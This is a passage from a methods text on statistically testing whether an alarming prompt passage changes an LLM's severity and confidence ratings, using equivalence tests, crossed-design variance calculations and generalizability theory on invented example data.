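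An analysis that held the thresholds fixed would make the opposite error and treat every reporting shift as a changed assessment. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes analysing scores from model graders with Bayesian generalised linear models, a flexible family of regression models. That flexibility doesn't solve this problem, because a Bayesian model with no stable items would divide the change between θ and the thresholds according to its prior assumptions.

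The researcher can choose a few accidents that the passage should not affect, hold θ constant for those accidents, and estimate the thresholds from their ratings after each passage, while letting θ vary for the other accidents. This method needs the same assumptions as the anchoring vignettes described earlier. It also needs stable items that the model can place correctly on the scale. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) used correct and incorrect answers to mark the top and bottom of a five-point scale, and first checked whether its judges could tell them apart. Without the answer key, the judges rated correct answers 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32 on average. With the key, the means were 4.90 and 1.60. The ratings given without the key would have been poor markers because many of them reflected the judges' mistakes.

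Even without stable items, uneven changes are somewhat informative. If the passage describes a fire and the model then uses stronger words for fires but not for falls, a threshold shift shared by both can't be the cause. But the model may still have a separate reporting habit for fires.

### Showing that a control stayed still

Formality, the control, rose by 0.1 in the invented data. This rise is not statistically significant, meaning that it could easily have occurred if the true change were zero. That doesn't show that formality stayed the same, because a small or noisy study can give a non-significant result even when the control has changed a lot.

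Suppose the researcher had tested only ten letters, and formality had risen by 0.5 with a standard error of 0.32. The change would not be significant (p = 0.15). But the 95% interval would run from −0.2 to 1.2, so the true rise in formality could be as large as the rise in severity.

In an *equivalence test*, the researcher presumes that a change is large enough to matter unless there is evidence against it. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, the largest change that would still count as negligible, and then tries to rule out larger changes in either direction. Here the margin is 0.3. The researcher had decided to count a rise in severity as specific only if at least 0.5 points remained after subtracting the control, and a general shift of 0.3 would still leave 0.8 of the 1.1-point rise.

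The standard error of the change in formality is 0.11. The two tests are

(0.1 + 0.3) ÷ 0.11 = 3.64

(0.3 − 0.1) ÷ 0.11 = 1.82

Both results must exceed a critical value, about 1.70 for this design, and both do. Equivalently, the 90% interval for the change runs from −0.09 to 0.29, which lies inside the margin. For this study's purposes, formality did not change. With a margin of 0.2, the same data would have failed the test, and the researcher could not have concluded either that formality changed or that it stayed the same. In a much larger study, a rise of 0.1 could be both statistically significant and negligible.

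*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) shows how much precision this can take. An earlier study had reported small demographic biases that pointed in one direction when models rated applicants and in the other when they ranked them. The new audit found no such reversal, but its main estimate was +0.01, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17, which is wide enough to contain a reversal of the published size. According to the paper, a null result means nothing without a detection floor, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect.

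The researchers had set margins equal to the published effects, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. After adding 12,000 hiring cases, they could rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions in the hiring rankings (p = 0.013). They decided to add these cases after seeing the first estimate, and kept the addition separate from the pre-registered tests.

A margin can also stop a researcher from dismissing an effect that looks small. Singh and colleagues tested whether the overall score depended on which of four invented users appeared in the simulated conversations. The choice of user accounted for only 3.1% of the random variation in the score. But they had agreed beforehand to call the effect negligible only if its standard deviation was below 15% of the residual standard deviation. It was about 20%, so they reported a minor influence rather than none.

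### What counts as an independent observation

The intervals above would be far too narrow if the researcher treated the 6,000 severity ratings as independent observations. Five runs of the same prompt about the same warehouse fire mostly repeat one judgement, and all the ratings from one prompt version share its passage and wording. The researcher wants to know whether the effect would hold for other accidents and frightening passages, so the relevant sample sizes are the numbers of accidents and prompt versions.

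In this design, every accident appears in every prompt version, which is called a *crossed* design. The standard error of the mean change in severity follows from

standard error² = Vₐ ÷ 60 + Vₚ ÷ 10 + Vₐₚ ÷ 600 + Vᵣ ÷ 3,000

The four variances describe how much the effect differs between accidents (Vₐ), between prompt versions (Vₚ), between particular combinations of the two (Vₐₚ), and between runs (Vᵣ). With invented values of 1.44, 0.25, 0.36 and 1.00, this comes to

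0.0240 + 0.0250 + 0.0006 + 0.0003 = 0.0499

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.22, and the 95% interval for the rise of 1.1 runs from about 0.6 to 1.6. Treating the 3,000 pairs of ratings as independent would give a standard error of 0.03 and an interval from 1.04 to 1.16. Raising the number of runs from 5 to 100 would require 20 times as many ratings but leave the standard error at 0.22. Doubling the number of prompt versions would reduce it to 0.19.

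Kapetanovic and colleagues allowed for this in the anchoring study. They ran each prompt 100 times at each of four temperatures, but calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling the 20 texts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fall of 0.71 was calculated from 16,000 scores, but its interval is still wide, from −1.14 to −0.25, because the effect varied greatly from text to text. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly treats its 210 responses as 13 groups, one for each question with usable scores.

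That study also shows why a researcher should report unreadable outputs. The judge gave replies that could not be parsed for 30 of the 210 responses, including every response to two questions. Accuracy was 0.928 on the rest. Across all 210, it was 0.852 if unreadable replies counted as rejections and 0.795 if they counted as errors. A frightening passage could make some replies unreadable, so the researcher should report the number of unreadable replies for each passage.

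*Generalizability theory*, which comes from educational testing, uses the same arithmetic to plan a study. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains it with simulated scores for 120 polite requests by learners of English. Three simulated models scored each request five times with each of four prompts. The repeated runs of a single model and prompt agreed closely, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. The relevant question, though, is how well one score would hold up with another acceptable prompt and model:

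1.089 ÷ (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74

The first number is the variance due to real differences between the requests. The others are the variances due to differences in how prompts order the requests, differences in how models order them, combinations of prompt and model, and differences between runs. Averaging over five runs divides only the last variance by five, which raises the result to 0.78. Using two prompts with each of two models takes four calls and raises the result to 0.88.

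Kishore's coefficient measures how well scores distinguish between requests. In a comparison of two passages, a wording that makes the model stricter affects the ratings after both, so its effect cancels out. Variation in the passage's effect doesn't cancel, so the worked example uses the variances of changes in ratings, not of the ratings themselves.

Averaging over more prompts and models also can't remove a bias they all share. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulated scores. The averaged scores met all the usual standards for reliability and agreement with human raters, and only a separate test against text length revealed the preference. Similarly, if all ten frightening passages described fires, the researcher couldn't tell whether fear or the topic of fire had raised the severity ratings.

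### The verdict on severity

The specific rise in severity is 1.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.5. The formality ratings passed the equivalence test, so a general push towards higher numbers can't account for the rise. When the model rated in words instead of numbers, severity also rose, by half a step, and formality stayed the same, which is evidence against a habit of choosing particular numbers. The model sent the ambulance to 66% of the accidents, close to the 70% expected from the pilot for accidents rated about 7.

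The results best support the conclusion that the passage changed the model's assessment of the accidents. However, this design cannot rule out that a habit of sounding concerned shifted the numbers, the words and the ambulance decisions together.

### The verdict on confidence

Confidence fell by 14 points and clarity by 13. The difference of −1 has a 90% interval from −3.2 to 1.2, which is within the 4-point margin the researcher had set. This equivalence test, rather than a failure to find a difference, shows that the fall was not specific to confidence.

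The model's confidence words didn't change, and it withheld 15% of its answers. If it had come to doubt both its answers and the clarity of the sentences, it should have called more answers "likely" instead of "almost certain" and withheld about 38% of them. The 90% interval for the rise in withheld answers is −2 to 4 percentage points, which is within the 5-point margin and far below the 24 points that the pilot suggested. A real loss of confidence could have gone undetected only if the model had also become readier to use strong words and more willing to answer, each by just enough to hide the loss.

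The results best support a reporting shift. The model may have become reluctant to write numbers near the top of a scale, which would fit the results because it would lower ratings of 91 and 92 without affecting a formality rating of 5.7. A system that withholds answers with confidence ratings below 80 would then withhold typical answers, even though the model was as sure of them as before.
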